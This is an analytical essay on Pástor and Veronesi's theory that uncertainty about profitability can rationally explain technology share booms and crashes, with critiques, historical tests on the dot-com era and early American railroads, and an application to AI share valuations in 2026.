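The model does better on the size of the crash. The profitability of Nasdaq companies fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. In response, an investor with the beliefs in the table's middle row would have cut expected extra profitability from 3 points to 0.9. The price-to-book ratio should then have fallen from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later, but it actually fell to 3.5. The authors call this a rough illustration, but it is more impressive than the match with the peak because they had not chosen the beliefs to fit the fall.

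### Uncertainty inferred from the price

The most obvious objection is that the argument is circular. Nobody measured how uncertain investors were in March 2000. Pástor and Veronesi looked for the level of uncertainty that would produce the observed price, and some level will produce almost any high price. Matching the price is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the price was rational.

Pástor and Veronesi answer this by checking their assumed uncertainty against volatility. As the table shows, the wrong assumptions would have required share prices to swing twice as much as they did, or far less. The abstract of the 2006 journal version gives the same reason for thinking the uncertainty plausible.

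Pástor and Veronesi also calculated how much uncertainty was needed to explain the share price of each of 2,691 Nasdaq companies. Two-thirds needed none, so the puzzle concerned a minority of very expensive shares. Companies that needed more uncertainty also tended to have more volatile shares, with a correlation of 0.53 between the square of that uncertainty and the volatility specific to each company. Other signs of uncertainty don't depend on share prices. Profitability varied much more among Nasdaq companies in the late 1990s than before, and technology companies were going public unusually young, so investors had only short records to judge.

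All this makes it likely that uncertainty was high, but it does not rule out a mania, which would also make prices high and volatile, especially for the companies that excited people most. The authors could also vary several assumptions to match only two main numbers, so the fit is less remarkable than it first appears. They accept that they have not ruled out explanations based on irrational behaviour. They argue only that such explanations are unnecessary, and they invite others to build a rival model that matches prices and volatility as well as theirs.

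The uncertainty needed to explain Nasdaq prices also changed over time in a way the model doesn't allow. It was about 3 points at the end of 1999 and 2000, then rose to about 4 at the end of 2001, well after the crash. In the model, uncertainty can only fall as investors learn. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge the inconsistency and say that a more complicated version, in which long-run profitability itself changes, would make high prices even easier to justify. Before 1990, Nasdaq shares were also less volatile than those on the older exchanges, although in the model they are always more volatile. Pástor and Veronesi explain that Nasdaq was a poor stand-in for technology at the time, since companies such as IBM traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

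### Uncertainty that affects every company

Another objection is that uncertainty can lower share prices by raising the discount rate. If investors don't know whether a whole technology will pay off, its companies are likely to succeed or fail together, so owning many of them gives little protection. If the technology matters enough to the economy, this risk becomes systematic, and investors require a higher return for bearing it.

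A small increase in r is enough to cancel the price gain from uncertainty. In the opening example, uncertainty raised the price from 25 to 33.3 times the dividend. If the same uncertainty also raised r from 10% to 10.83%, the price would fall back to 25 times the dividend.

Pástor and Veronesi allow for some of this in the Nasdaq paper. In their model, raising uncertainty from zero to 4 points increases the extra return investors require on Nasdaq shares from 5.36% to 6.62%. The prices in the table already include this effect, and uncertainty still raises them because the discount rate rises too little to offset the chance of very high profits.

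They also tried a version in which Nasdaq's profitability affects consumption growth across the economy. In 1999 Nasdaq dividends paid for less than one-seventh of one percent of American consumption. With a link of that strength, 3 points of uncertainty raised the required return by 0.73 points, compared with 0.67 without the link. With links up to 20 times stronger, the increase was at most 0.84 points. This is a good reply for the Nasdaq of 2000, but it depends on technology companies being a small part of the economy.

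Pástor and Veronesi make a more general claim in a later survey, *Learning in Financial Markets* (2009). They write that uncertainty about growth can raise or lower the discount rate, but its overall effect on the ratio of price to dividend is positive. Their proof applies to an economy in which everyone behaves like a single typical investor.

The proof supports the argument about technology shares less than it seems to. If the typical investor is risk-averse enough, faster growth lowers the price-to-dividend ratio, because people who expect to be richer want to spend more now, and interest rates have to rise before they will save. Uncertainty still raises the ratio, but the extra value then comes from the possibility of slow growth rather than the hope of owning the next Microsoft.

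Uncertainty adds most to prices when investors require low returns, because more of a share's value then lies in the distant future. With no extra profitability expected, 3 points of uncertainty multiply Nasdaq's value by 1.41 if the equity premium is 1%, but by only 1.08 if it is 8%. An increase in the discount rate, r, therefore lowers the value of shares with uncertain growth more. In the opening example, raising r from 10% to 12% cuts the value of the share with certain growth by a third and the uncertain one by 44%. Dalio expects higher interest rates to bring down AI shares, and Pástor's theory is consistent with that.

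### Palm, 3Com and short selling

The clearest case of irrational pricing comes from March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. 3Com, which made network equipment, sold a small part of its handheld-computer subsidiary, Palm, to the public. Palm's shares rose so high that 3Com's remaining stake was worth more on paper than all of 3Com, including its other businesses.

Uncertainty about Palm cannot explain this. If the chance of enormous profits made Palm shares valuable, the Palm shares that 3Com owned were just as valuable. An investor who wanted Palm shares could have got them more cheaply by buying 3Com.

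Pástor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally in the late 1990s, and they cite research on cases like Palm. Their claim is about the overall level of technology prices, so one mispriced share cannot refute it. But Palm weakens the presumption that the market would have corrected any large mistake. Investors needed only arithmetic to see that Palm was mispriced, while estimating Yahoo's profits over 15 years was much harder.

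*Short sale constraints and overpricing*, a survey by the fund manager Owen Lamont, discusses Palm as a case of extreme overpricing. Investors who saw the mistake could have bet against Palm by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. But shares can be difficult or even impossible to find because there is no central market for borrowing them, and if pessimists can't sell, optimists may set the price.

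In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson (2003) apply this explanation to Internet shares in general. After a company goes public, a lock-up agreement usually stops founders and early investors from selling for a fixed period. When lock-ups ended, Internet shares fell by as much as 33% relative to the index over the next six months. An unusually large number of lock-ups ended in the spring and second half of 2000, and Ofek and Richardson think these new sellers were one reason the bubble burst.

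These falls are hard to explain with the rational-uncertainty account, because everyone can know in advance when a lock-up will end. The date itself contains no news about profits, so a rational price should already reflect it. Heavy selling by insiders can be news, though, since it suggests that the people who know the company best think it is overpriced. Many lock-ups also ended while technology companies' profits were collapsing, which makes it hard to separate the two causes.

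Pástor and Veronesi reply that nobody has shown that limits on short selling were strong enough to explain the level or volatility of Nasdaq prices. In their survey, they also cite the economists Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz, who argued in 2006 that such limits did not cause the Nasdaq boom.

Older theory gives them some support. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, found that limits on short selling make prices slower to reflect bad news but do not push them up on average, because rational buyers allow for the pessimists whom the limits keep out of the market. The limits can cause lasting overpricing only if buyers fail to allow for those pessimists, so the explanation again depends on irrationality.

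The economist John Cochrane proposed something in between. His *Stocks as money* (2003) argues that people paid too much for technology shares for much the same reason that they hold cash, which earns little but is useful for transactions. A trader who expects to own a share for a few days and profit from its swings may not care much about its return over ten years. Cochrane starts with the example of Palm and 3Com and says that only this view connects high prices with heavy trading, high volatility, a small supply of shares and limits on short selling. The Nasdaq paper discusses an earlier version of his work and criticizes it, like the short-selling explanation, for not showing that the effect was large enough and for not explaining the volatility.

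Pástor and Veronesi put numbers on their explanation, but it cannot account for Palm, as Cochrane's does. Both explanations could be partly right. Uncertainty could justify a price well above one based on ordinary forecasts, and eager traders could push it higher still. In that case, Nasdaq shares in March 2000 were overpriced, but by less than most critics thought.

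## Why rationally priced shares can still collapse

In Pástor and Veronesi's two earlier papers, technology shares collapse when profits disappoint. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) describes a collapse that happens because the technology succeeds. In its model, every price is correct given what investors know at the time, yet shares typically soar and then fall steeply during a technological revolution. AI shares could therefore be fairly priced and still crash.

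### An old economy and a small new one

The model has two sectors, an old economy and a new one. The old economy holds practically all the capital and produces everyone's wealth. Its productivity, meaning the yearly output from each dollar of capital, fluctuates around an average of 12.17%. At a date t∗, a new technology appears, and a few companies form the new economy to use it. These companies are so small that their results don't affect anyone's total wealth.

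If the old economy switched to the new technology, its average productivity would change by an unknown amount, ψ. Investors initially estimate ψ at zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so they think the technology is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. Switching uses up a tenth of the economy's capital and is irreversible.

Pástor and Veronesi model all investors as one typical person who cares about total wealth at a final date T, 30 years after the start. This person dislikes risk, so they won't switch immediately when the chances of gain and loss are even. But they lose nothing by watching the small companies, and may find a technology worth adopting. Pástor and Veronesi compare this to dating before marriage, since marrying a new acquaintance is usually unwise.

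### Learning and the decision to adopt

Let ψ̂ₜ be investors' best estimate of ψ at time t, and σ̂ₜ their uncertainty about it. The estimate changes only when the new companies' results surprise them:

dψ̂ₜ = σ̂ₜ² (φ/σN,1) dZ̃₁,ₜ

The term dZ̃₁,ₜ is the surprise, after allowing for shocks that also hit the old economy. φ is the speed at which productivity returns to its average, and σN,1 is the size of the random shocks that hit only the new economy. A surprise moves the estimate further when investors are more uncertain or the results are less noisy. Meanwhile uncertainty shrinks by the learning rule from the 2002 paper, here with the constant k written out:

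1/σ̂ₜ² = 1/σ̂ₜ∗² + (φ/σN,1)² (t − t∗)

With the 2009 paper's values (φ = 0.3551 and σN,1 = 0.07), learning is slow. Eight years of results reduce the uncertainty from 4 points to about 3.5.

In the simplest version of the model, the decision comes on a fixed date t∗∗, eight years after the invention. The investor adopts the technology everywhere if

ψ̂ₜ∗∗ ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A₂(τ) + ½(γ − 1) A₂(τ) σ̂ₜ∗∗²

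Here κ is the share of capital that the switch uses up (0.1), γ is risk aversion (4), and τ is the time left until T. A₂(τ) equals τ − (1 − e^(−φτ))/φ, which is a little less than τ because productivity takes time to reach its new average. The first term on the right is the gain needed to recover the cost of switching. The second term compensates for risk, because the investor doesn't know the true ψ when deciding.

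With the paper's values, the estimated gain has to reach about 4 percentage points a year to justify switching. Less than 0.6 of a point covers the cost of switching, and the rest compensates for risk. Since the estimate starts at zero and moves slowly, only about 2% of new technologies reach that level.

### Why good news can lower a share price

Good news about the technology raises the new companies' expected profits, which pushes their share prices up. It also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, which pushes the prices down.

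The second effect can lower a share's price even when its expected payout doesn't change. Suppose a share will pay $200 if a new technology works and nothing if it fails, with equal probability, and safe bonds pay no interest. If the technology stays small, the outcome doesn't affect investors' other wealth, and the share is worth its expected payout of $100. Now suppose the whole economy depends on the technology, so everyone will be 10% richer than normal if it works and 10% poorer if it fails. The share then pays out only when people are already well off and an extra dollar matters less to them. For an investor with the paper's level of risk aversion, its value falls to about $62.

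In the terms of the earlier papers, the risk has changed from idiosyncratic to systematic. While the technology is small, uncertainty about it raises prices, through the convexity that the 2002 paper relied on. Once adoption is certain, the same uncertainty lowers them. The formulas for the new companies' price-to-book ratio are identical in the two cases except for one term in the exponent:

- without adoption: +½ A₂(τ)² σ̂²
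- with adoption: +½ (1 − 2γ) A₂(τ)² σ̂²

With γ at 4, the multiplier on A₂(τ)²σ̂² changes from +0.5 to −3.5. Suppose that on the decision date the estimate is just above the threshold in one world and just below it in another. Expected profits are almost the same in both, but by the formulas, shares are worth about 80% less in the world that adopts the technology.

When a technology is new, adoption is so unlikely that good news barely changes the discount rate, and prices rise. As adoption becomes likely, each piece of good news raises the discount rate more, until the higher rate outweighs the good news and prices fall. Old-economy shares also fall, but new-economy shares fall further because their beta rises. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the rest of the market, and in the simulations it doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 in the second half of a revolution.

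The investor in the model adopts the new technology because doing so raises expected wealth, even though the market then puts a lower price on each dollar of risky future profit and the investor's own shares lose value. The new companies gain nothing from the switch, since they already use the technology and don't own it. Pástor and Veronesi's example is Amazon, an early user of the Internet that did not own it.

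### A pattern visible only in hindsight

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of this economy. In the small share that ended in adoption, the new companies' price-to-book ratio rose and then fell by an average of 2.9 over about five years. In a tenth of these histories, the fall took less than 2.6 years. The rise and fall were larger when investors started out more uncertain or when the decision came after six years instead of eight.

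Yet the investor in the model never expected prices to fall. Across all 50,000 histories, average returns equalled what investors had required for the risk. The boom and bust appeared only when Pástor and Veronesi selected the histories that ended in adoption, as historians do when they study railways or the Internet. A technology reaches adoption only after an unusually long run of good news. The early part of that run raises prices and the later part lowers them, but nobody knows at the time whether the run will continue.

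Investors therefore can't use the pattern as a trading rule. Someone who bets against the shares near their peak is betting that the technology will succeed. If the next results disappoint, adoption becomes less likely, the discount rate falls, and the shares can rise. Required returns are also highest when adoption is close, so anyone who sells then gives up a large expected gain.

Dalio and Pástor disagree more clearly about whether a crash can be predicted than about whether one is possible. Dalio thinks debt, interest rates and buyers' behaviour can show that a bubble is close to bursting. In the 2009 model, no public information can show that a fall is coming, because the price would already reflect it. The model also has no forced sellers, since its one typical investor has nobody to borrow from.

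### Internet shares, 1992–2005

To test the model, Pástor and Veronesi used the Nasdaq index to represent the new economy and the shares on the New York and American exchanges to represent the old one. They calculated beta and volatility each day from the previous 500 trading days, about two years. For comparison, they simulated revolutions lasting six years.

| | Model, average revolution | Data |
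| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta of new-economy shares | Falls from 0.9 to 0.7, then rises to 1.65 | Falls from about 1.2 to 1.0 by 1997, then rises to 2.0 by mid-2002 |
| Volatility of new-economy shares | Rises to over 65% a year | Rises from 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002 |
| Volatility of old-economy shares | Doubles to 38% | Rises from 8% in 1995 to 21% in late 2002 |
| New-economy share prices | Rise fivefold, then halve | Quadruple from 1996 to March 2000, then return to their 1996 level by October 2002 |
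| Old-economy share prices | Much smaller rise and fall | Much smaller rise and fall |

The actual changes were all in the directions the model predicts. The rise in beta is the most informative result, because if buyers were simply overexcited, there would be no particular reason to expect it. The sizes of the changes match less well. Actual volatility was much lower than in the model, and prices fell much further.

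The model also implies that productivity starts to improve once adoption is complete. The three-year average growth rate of American productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005. Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the economy had adopted the Internet on a large scale by 2002.

However, the authors infer that date, which nobody observed independently, from the peak in beta and the bottom in prices, and then describe those same movements as consistent with it. The 500-day window also makes the timing less precise, since a beta peak in mid-2002 reflects returns going back to mid-2000.

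Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan ran a more direct test, which Pástor and Veronesi cite, on 252 traditional companies that launched commercial websites between 1995 and 2004. They found that companies launching before March 2000 took on more firm-specific risk, while those launching later took on more systematic risk. This is the shift the model describes, seen in individual firms. However, the later group launched mostly during and after a crash, when shares tend to move together anyway.

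### Railroads before the Civil War

Pástor and Veronesi built their model with recent booms in mind, so they also tested it on the early American railroad boom, whose share prices researchers do not seem to have analysed before. Steam railroads reached the United States around 1830, and for two decades it was unclear how much they would matter. Sceptics worried that sparks from the engines would set fire to buildings and fields. More sober critics doubted that trains could carry heavy freight cheaply, and waterways still carried most freight in the late 1840s.

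The doubts faded in the 1850s, when the network grew from 9,021 to 30,626 miles. In 1856, builders completed the Illinois Central (then the world's longest railroad), the first railroad in California, and the first railroad bridge over the Mississippi. Pástor and Veronesi therefore place large-scale adoption around 1857.

The share prices come from a database of New York Stock Exchange records compiled by William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Liang Peng. The railroad index's beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, then fell to about 1.0 just after 1857. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares lost 58.3% of their value and other shares 33.9%. The price of railroad shares fell from 24.9 times their yearly dividends in 1846 to a low of 6.5 times in 1857, just as railroads were becoming the dominant form of transport. The ratio for other shares fell from 14.0 to 9.1 over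 the same period. Volatility jumped in 1857 to 33.5% for railroads and 23.1% for other shares.

No month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroads, and some months have none. Each beta is estimated from only 36 monthly returns, so the margins of error are wide. The index also leaves out dividends, which exaggerates the long decline in both groups.

Other causes could have produced the same numbers. The stock market hit bottom in October 1857 amid a banking panic that followed embezzlement at the Ohio Life Insurance and Trust Company. Pástor and Veronesi reply that the trouble began months earlier, citing the economist Frederic Mishkin's finding that interest rates rose and share prices fell before the panic. They interpret this as the higher discount rate their theory requires. But Dalio also describes 1929 as a rise in interest rates followed by falling share prices and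 bank failures, so this evidence doesn't favour Pástor's explanation over his.

Railroads had also borrowed heavily, with bonds supplying somewhat less than half of their capital in 1850. When an indebted company's shares fall, its debt grows relative to their value, which raises the shares' beta and volatility even if the technology is no riskier than before. The companies may also have built too much track. The model can't represent overbuilding because it includes almost no investment in the new technology.

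Both tests cover technologies that succeeded. The model also implies that when a technology never spreads, its companies' beta stays roughly flat and their shares don't boom and crash. Pástor and Veronesi did not look for such cases. A failed technology whose companies' shares boomed and crashed while their beta rose sharply would count against the explanation. Several failures without this pattern would support it more than a third success would.

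### When adoption can come at any time

The most serious theoretical objection to the model is its fixed decision date, because in reality nobody has to decide in year eight whether to adopt a technology or give it up forever. Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which the investor can adopt at any time, and reported very similar results. But for that version they showed price-to-book ratios, not prices.

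Gutierrez and Ready (2026) ran Pástor and Veronesi's code and plotted the prices in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. With a flexible adoption date and the original parameter values, new-economy shares rise steadily until adoption. The price-to-book ratio still falls, but only because book value grows faster than the share price. Investors expect productivity to return towards normal after a run of exceptional results, so the falling ratio neither surprises them nor causes a loss.

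Gutierrez and Ready explain the difference with an approximation:

log price ≈ log price if adoption came now + [(expected adoption date − t)/(T − t)] × γ A₂(τ)² σ̂²

The last product is the gap between the never-adopt and adopt-now values that produced the 80% difference above. The sooner investors expect adoption, the more of that gap the share price has already lost. With a fixed date, a small piece of good news at the last moment can change the expectation from "never" to "now", and the price loses most of the gap at once. With a flexible date, each piece of good news brings expected adoption a little closer from the beginning, so the discount rate rises in small steps, and higher expected profits outweigh each step.

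They tried 16 other parameter combinations, and none produced a price bubble when the date was flexible. A bubble appeared only with extreme values, such as very high risk aversion combined with profitability shocks that lose half their effect in less than six months, compared with about two years in the original. Even then, it appeared only for technologies at least four standard deviations better than expected.

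This objection is strong because it comes from the original model and code. Pástor and Veronesi do not seem to have published a reply. The shift from idiosyncratic to systematic risk and the fall in price-to-book ratios still occur, but the crash disappears in the more realistic version. Defending the crash would require showing that adoption happens suddenly, for example because a regulator's decision or a common standard makes many companies switch together. That may be true of some technologies, but the railroads spread over decades.

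Gutierrez and Ready also looked for this mechanism in the dot-com crash. If adoption risk brought prices down, shares should have fallen while profits were still improving. But they found that among the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales, both actual and forecast profitability fell sharply as prices collapsed. This fits Pástor and Veronesi's earlier Nasdaq paper better than their 2009 paper, in which prices fall despite good news about profitability.

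The 2009 paper offers a partial defence. In the basic model all output is profit, but Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that new technology tends in the long run to benefit workers and consumers instead of producers. They built another version in which the productivity gains last but the extra profits eventually go to labour. What shareholders receive then depends on profits, while the riskiness of everyone's wealth depends on productivity. This also shows how Pástor could connect uncertain productivity, the subject of Stroukal's paraphrase, to share prices. This version still produces a boom and bust, though they are weaker unless Pástor and Veronesi change other parameters. But it assumes only that profit gains end earlier than productivity gains, which is much milder than the collapse in profits of 2000 and 2001.

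### Competing firms, investment and irrational buyers

A single investor who decides for the whole economy can accept lower share prices in exchange for higher expected wealth, but real companies compete, and their managers are supposed to maximise the value of their own shares. Pástor and Veronesi therefore also model an economy in which each company decides for itself. In this version, the technology works better when more companies use it, so a company gains by adopting it once others have. Each company ignores the systematic risk that its decision adds for everyone else, and together they lower the value of all their shares.

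The answer works, but the size of the benefit from using the same technology as everyone else was chosen to make the result match the original model exactly. With the paper's parameter values, that benefit is more than 4 percentage points of productivity a year, over a third of the normal level. Such a benefit is plausible for a communications network but harder to assume for every new technology.

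A larger gap is that, as Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge, their model fails to predict the investment that often accompanies technological revolutions. They give the unused optical fibre of the 1990s as an example of building too much. They also don't rule out irrational buyers, who "could certainly be a part of the story". But they argue against a purely irrational explanation because systematic risk rose sharply in both of their cases, and it usually has no role in theories of investor psychology.

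Forced selling of the kind Dalio describes could also produce that rise in beta, because it pushes down many shares at once. A higher beta near the end of a boom is therefore evidence against explanations based only on investor mood, but much weaker evidence against Dalio's explanation.

### The 2025 Ross Prize

The 2009 paper attracted new attention during the AI boom. In September 2025 it won the ninth Stephen A. Ross Prize, worth $75,000, from the Foundation for Advancement of Research in Financial Economics (FARFE), a consortium of finance academics and practitioners. In its *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize*, FARFE praised the paper for showing that booms and busts can be consistent with fully rational behaviour, and added that the pattern "may be emerging again" with AI shares.

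Pástor and Veronesi gave the prize lecture on 18 October 2025 at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference centre, according to the conference programme (FARFE, 2025). If they said anything about AI there, it does not seem to be public. The remark about AI shares in the press release is the foundation's own, so it shouldn't count as their opinion.

Ten days later, the columnist Justin Fox wrote in *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) that the price multiples of AI shares will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. He added that the models don't predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. His careful reading holds up against the later criticism because price-to-book ratios fall in both versions of the 2009 model.

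According to Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, researchers at the European Central Bank compared a rational account of AI share prices with one based on overconfidence and concluded that a sharp repricing was possible under either. In the rational account, the spread of AI beyond a few leading companies triggers the repricing by turning their risk into a risk for the whole economy. If Gutierrez and Ready are right, that spread would have to be sudden to cause a crash on its own.

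## Whether uncertainty can justify today's AI share prices

In the autumn of 2026, the American stock market looked almost as expensive as in early 2000 by one common measure and slightly cheap by another. Pástor's theory has a lot to explain if the first measure is right, but very little if the second is.

### Cheap on forecasts, expensive on history

The forward price-earnings ratio divides a share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. For the S&P 500 it was 23.1 on 29 October 2025, according to Butters, an analyst at the data company FactSet. By 16 October 2026 it had fallen to 19.0, as Landoni and Wang (2025) report in an updated version of *AI Bubble*. On 5 November it was 17.7, below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The ratio fell mainly because profit forecasts had risen 34%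 since the start of the year, while share prices had risen only 7%.

Technology share valuations changed even more. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer of Truist Wealth, put the sector at about 17 times forward earnings in early November, compared with 32 times in October 2025, according to 金融界's *科技股估值9年来首次比大盘“便宜”* (2026) ("Technology shares 'cheaper' than the market for the first time in nine years"). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, traded at about 18 times forward earnings on 19 October.

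The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The S&P 500's CAPE was 41.07 on 1 October 2026. Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles who wrote the second half of Grantham's *Valuing AI* (2026), puts the average since 1880 at 17.6 and the record, from early 2000, at 43.5.

| S&P 500 | Early 2000 | 2026 |
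| --- | --- | --- |
| Price relative to recent earnings | 35 | About 21 (6 October) |
| CAPE | 43.5 | 41.1 (1 October) |
| Analysts' forecast of long-term earnings growth | 18.6% a year | 20.2% a year (June) |

The figure of 21 is the index's record close of 7,818.93 divided by 2026 earnings of about $367 per share. Dow Jones' *S&P 500 Falls 0.35% to 7592.40* (2026) dates that close to 6 October.

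The forward ratio and CAPE divide the same share price by different measures of earnings. A CAPE of 41 and a forward ratio of 19 in the same month mean that analysts expect next year's profits to be more than twice the average of the past decade. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because analysts' forecasts usually leave out one-off costs. The market is priced normally if profits stay at the forecast level, but if they fall back to their ten-year average, investors are paying about 40 times sustainable earnings.

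Over the past 25 years, analysts' forecasts of S&P 500 earnings for the coming year have been 5.9% too high on average, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). But in October 2025 they expected 2026 earnings of $304.88 per share, about a sixth less than companies went on to earn. Someone who called the market expensive at that time was partly relying on that low forecast.

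There are still reasons to doubt that the new level will last. FactSet reported that profit margins in the third quarter of 2026 were the second-highest in more than 15 years. Chancellor also quotes the strategist Gerard Minack on how an investment boom inflates profits. A chipmaker reports its whole profit on a chip as soon as it sells it, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years, so total profits rise while companies are building quickly and fall when they slow down.

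Shares outside AI are also expensive. By August 2026 the largest technology companies' earnings had been growing faster than their share prices, while other S&P 500 shares had become more expensive, according to The Irish Times' *Big tech is getting bigger, but its valuations are shrinking* (2026). Uncertainty about technology profits can't easily explain high share prices at companies such as soap makers and car insurers.

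### The growth that prices assume

The dividend formula gives a rough idea of how much growth investors are paying for. If companies pay out half their profits, shares at 17.7 times forward earnings cost about 35 times next year's payout, so growth has to be 2.8 percentage points below the return investors require.

The ten-year US government bond yielded 4.86% on 7 November, according to The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), a partly AI-written article. Adding a 3% equity premium gives a required return of about 7.9% and implied growth of about 5% a year forever. The growth rate includes inflation, so it is not far from the usual growth of the American economy in dollars.

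The result is less reassuring if average earnings over ten years are a better guide to what companies can earn. The same article puts CAPE, which uses that average, near 39 in early November, and this raises implied growth to about 6.6% a year. Profits can't grow faster than the economy forever, because they would eventually exceed its total output.

Goldman Sachs made a more careful calculation of this kind in October 2025. According to Landoni and Wang's summary, share prices implied long-run dividend growth that was implausibly high, but lower than in 2000 or during the "Nifty Fifty" boom in large American companies, which ended in the early 1970s. The forward multiple has fallen by almost a quarter since October 2025, though higher interest rates have offset some of the improvement by raising the return investors require.

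### Working backwards from the price

Pástor and Veronesi's formula, exp(σ²T²/2), gives the factor by which uncertainty multiplies a company's value when its advantage lasts T years. For uncertainty to explain a share price 50% higher than expected growth justifies, exp(σ²T²/2) must equal 1.5, so σT must be about 0.9.

| Price above what expected growth justifies | σT | Uncertainty needed over 10 years (points a year) | Uncertainty needed over 20 years (points a year) |
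| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.60 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 1.18 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 200% | 1.48 | 14.8 | 7.4 |

An uncertainty of 4.5 points has a large effect because it applies to average growth over two decades. It implies roughly a one-in-six chance that the company ends up more than 2.5 times as large as in the typical outcome, and the same chance that it ends up less than 41% as large. Pástor and Veronesi needed about this much uncertainty to explain Yahoo's price in 2000.

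The table also shows that raising the premium from 50% to 200% takes only about two-thirds more uncertainty. Nobody can measure investors' uncertainty about the 2040s that precisely, so the formula can make very different prices look reasonable.

In October 2025 the technology sector's forward multiple was about 39% higher than the whole market's. If investors expected the same growth from both, uncertainty of about 4 percentage points over 20 years, or 8 over ten, would have justified the difference. They probably expected technology companies to grow faster, in which case less uncertainty would have been enough. By early November 2026 the sector's multiple was slightly lower than the market's, so there was no premium for uncertainty to justify.

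That result is a problem for both Pástor's theory and the view that the shares are overpriced. AI companies' profits had not become easy to predict in a year, so convexity should still have kept the companies' multiples above average. Either investors didn't believe the profit forecasts, or they had begun to demand a higher return for holding AI shares.

The theory has more to explain at younger companies. In January 2026 Chancellor cited reports of a $750 billion valuation for OpenAI, which had projected revenue of $12 billion for 2025. If an investor buying at that valuation requires a return of 12% a year and expects the company to be worth five times its annual revenue in ten years, revenue has to grow by 44% a year, to about $466 billion.

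If the investor's uncertainty about growth is 20 percentage points a year, typical growth of only 18% is enough, because a few enormous outcomes pull up the average. This implies a two-in-three chance that revenue in ten years will be between about $9 billion and $466 billion, which seems a reasonable range for such a young company. But the investor would also have an 84% chance of earning less than the required 12%. The calculation also favors OpenAI because it ignores the company's losses and any new shares it sells to cover them.

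### Do forecasts differ by that much?

Profit forecasts for the next few years differ a lot, but that uncertainty doesn't extend far enough into the future to justify today's AI share prices. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management calculated that analysts have predicted average S&P 500 earnings growth of 13% a year since 1985, while actual growth has been closer to 7%. By June 2026 they were predicting 20.2%, according to *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

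Suppose an investor thinks profits are equally likely to grow by 20.2% or 7% a year for the next five years, and then at the same rate in either case. Average profits after five years are only about 4% higher than if growth were certain to be midway between the two rates. If the same two rates could last for 20 years, the difference would be about 76%. Disagreement over the next few years therefore justifies very little of a high price. How long an unusual growth rate could last matters much more, and few published forecasts cover that.

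Estimates of what AI has to earn also vary widely. Landoni and Wang apply two methods to the $732.5 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026. This spending would need to bring in about $261 billion of revenue a year based on ratios from Boston Consulting Group, or $879 billion based on the investor Harris Kupperman's assumptions. The two methods assume different profit margins and required returns, and neither predicts what customers will pay. The range shows that the economics of data centres are uncertain, but it doesn't show that very large profits are likely.

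In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman judged in November 2026 that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors become more certain only as results arrive, so weak and disputed evidence keeps their uncertainty high but gives them no reason to expect large gains.

At the other extreme, Chancellor cites a report from the foundation Coefficient Giving arguing that advanced AI could make the economy double every two to three years. These forecasts easily cover a range of 4.5 points a year, but an investor still has to decide how likely the extreme ones are.

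Suppose there is a 7% chance that the economy doubles every three years for a decade, and otherwise it grows by 2% a year. If profits grow in line with the economy, they end the decade about eight times higher in the fast case than in the slow one. The 7% chance then raises average future profits by about half, which seems enough to justify a 50% premium.

But investors would also be about eight times richer in the fast case, so an extra dollar would matter much less to them. If they are mildly averse to risk (a value of 1 in the 2009 paper's terms) and interest rates stay the same, the 7% chance raises share prices by about 7%. With the value of 4 that Pástor and Veronesi used, it barely raises them. The most dramatic forecasts about AI therefore do little to justify high share prices across the whole market.

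Uncertainty about which companies will win is different, because an investor can diversify it away. It can make each company's shares look expensive relative to its most likely profits, but it can't do this for AI companies as a group, since one company's gain is then largely another's loss. JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that 30 AI-linked companies made up 44% of the S&P 500's value, according to Chancellor. When Pástor and Veronesi defended Nasdaq prices, they could point out that technology companies' dividends paid for a tiny part of American consumption. That defence is much harder to use for a group this large.

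Large economy-wide effects could still support high prices in one situation. If AI raised profits by replacing workers, AI companies' shares would pay most when wages fell. Someone who feared losing a job to AI would then have good reason to buy them, even at a low expected return. However, the richest tenth of Americans own most shares, so the people who most need this insurance have little influence on prices.

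Uncertainty can thus justify a substantial premium for a young AI company whose advantage might last for decades. It is much less able to justify one for the large companies that make up most of the market, although by November 2026 their shares had almost no premium left.

### Grantham's distance from trend

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, calls any asset a bubble when its price, after inflation, is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. This test doesn't require an estimate of future profits. If prices followed a bell curve, they would be that far above trend about one time in 44.

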